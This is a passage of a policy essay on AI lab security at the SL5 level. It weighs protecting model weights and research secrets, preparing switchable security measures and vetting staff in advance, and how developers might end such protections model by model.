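Aschenbrenner disagrees about how much the ideas matter. In Situational Awareness he estimates that stealing American developers' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power, and he wanted developers to protect those secrets years before weights needed the same protection. He also thinks developers can protect them, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

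If Aschenbrenner is right, a developer can't protect only its weights. It would also have to compartmentalise some research and watch some of its staff closely, which are the less recoverable measures. But his figure of dozens would keep those measures fairly small. A developer could restrict 40 people who know how a new training method works and leave its other 960 researchers free to discuss everything else. If many breakthroughs each had their own 40 people, though, the groups couldn't combine their discoveries.

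Brundage suggests ways to share the cost of developing better security. Public or charitable funding could pay for well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy it, and tax credits could go to chip makers that improve confidential computing. If ten companies equally share the cost of a $500 million project that turns out to be unnecessary, each loses only $50 million.

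Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* gave this idea some support, ranking confidential computing fourth in importance and joint public-private security work sixth. But the three priorities they rated most cost-effective were more modest: a public collection of security tools and guidance, standards for testing defences with simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. One flaw in shared technology could also expose every company that uses it. For that reason, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites.

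### Starting before a crackdown

Aschenbrenner argues for tightening security gradually, before the government demands it all at once. His argument also supports preparing early. He expects securing model weights to take several rounds of trial and error, so money alone could not make up for a late start.

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 illustrates his point on a small scale. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains, Anthropic switched off its two models for everyone because it had no way to screen users by nationality. With such screening, it could have kept part of the service running. A developer that prepares more selective controls in advance can respond to a sudden demand with a smaller restriction.

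Preparation differs from gradual tightening, which puts staff under stricter rules from the start. A developer that only prepares can build the secure network, test it for a weekend and then return to normal. It gets less practice, so activation will probably go less smoothly, but it avoids most of the slowdown if the threat never arrives.

### Paying for a switch that nobody uses

Preparation still slows a developer down. Suppose it takes up 2% of the developer's research effort for two years, a delay of about half a month, and activating SL5 would add another month. An unprepared developer that needed SL5 would have to run a crash programme that halved its speed for six months, a delay of three months. Preparation therefore saves two months at activation but adds half a month whether or not SL5 is needed, so it reduces the expected delay if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 24%.

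These figures are invented, and they leave out money and the risk of theft during a crash programme. But they show why preparation is easier to justify than full SL5 from the start. A 10% slowdown over the same two years would delay the developer by 2.4 months, which is more than preparation could save even if the developer were certain to need SL5.

Preparation also goes out of date. A building designed for today's chips may not suit the next generation's power and cooling needs, and a new model may be too large for the old enclave. Developers would then have to spend the half-month repeatedly. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. This work should provide better estimates of these costs.

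Being able to switch on SL5 quickly could also make excessive security more likely. A government may hesitate to demand SL5 if it knows companies need years to reach it. If companies need only six months, an official responding to a frightening report can demand it more easily, and might do so for a threat that a smaller measure would have stopped.

### Vetting people in advance

Staff rules are much harder to hold in reserve than hardware. A developer can test a bandwidth limit overnight, but imposing a travel rule for one night wouldn't show whether researchers would resign if it were permanent. Testing the rule on volunteers would not help much, because the people most likely to resign would be the least likely to volunteer.

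Vetting also takes too long to leave until the last moment. Suppose 500 people need the highest level of vetting, each check takes 40 hours of an investigator's time, and the developer has 20 investigators each working 160 hours a month. The checks would take just over six months, longer than the activation period. The developer would have to start earlier, so staff would face questions about their finances and foreign contacts even if it never activated SL5.

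Some obligations would also continue afterwards. The draft requires people at the highest vetting level to accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The company could lift those restrictions when it lifts SL5, but someone who had already turned down a job because of the restrictions would not get that job back.

California law makes advance vetting harder still by giving job candidates the right to request a copy of certain background reports. Just Security cites testimony that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they would not want a suspected spy to read the findings. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5 and ask whether the government would have to help.

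Just Security also favours matching the checks to each person's access, reserving the most rigorous review for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This would make vetting easier to switch on and off, because the developer could prepare those few people in advance and leave everyone else alone. It would work best alongside Brundage's weights-first approach.

### Turning it off

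The task force has a target for activating SL5, but none for ending it. Organisations are reluctant to lift security rules, so a developer could easily prepare measures that it switches on and never switches off. Anthropic did plan for possible removal when it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did not yet know whether the model needed them, and said that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that it did not. More capable models soon followed, so it may never have been worth settling whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

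That suggests it would be more practical to end the protection one model at a time. A stolen copy adds little danger once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, and in 2026 downloadable models trailed private ones by about four months on average. A developer could set a date to review each model and move it out of the enclave once comparable models are public, unless someone can show that it still has an unusually dangerous ability.

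This would let older models out of the enclave, but the newest model, which researchers need most, would always be inside. For a company that stays at the frontier, the enclave is effectively permanent. If it slows research by 5%, the company falls three months behind over five years, even though the restrictions on each model are temporary.
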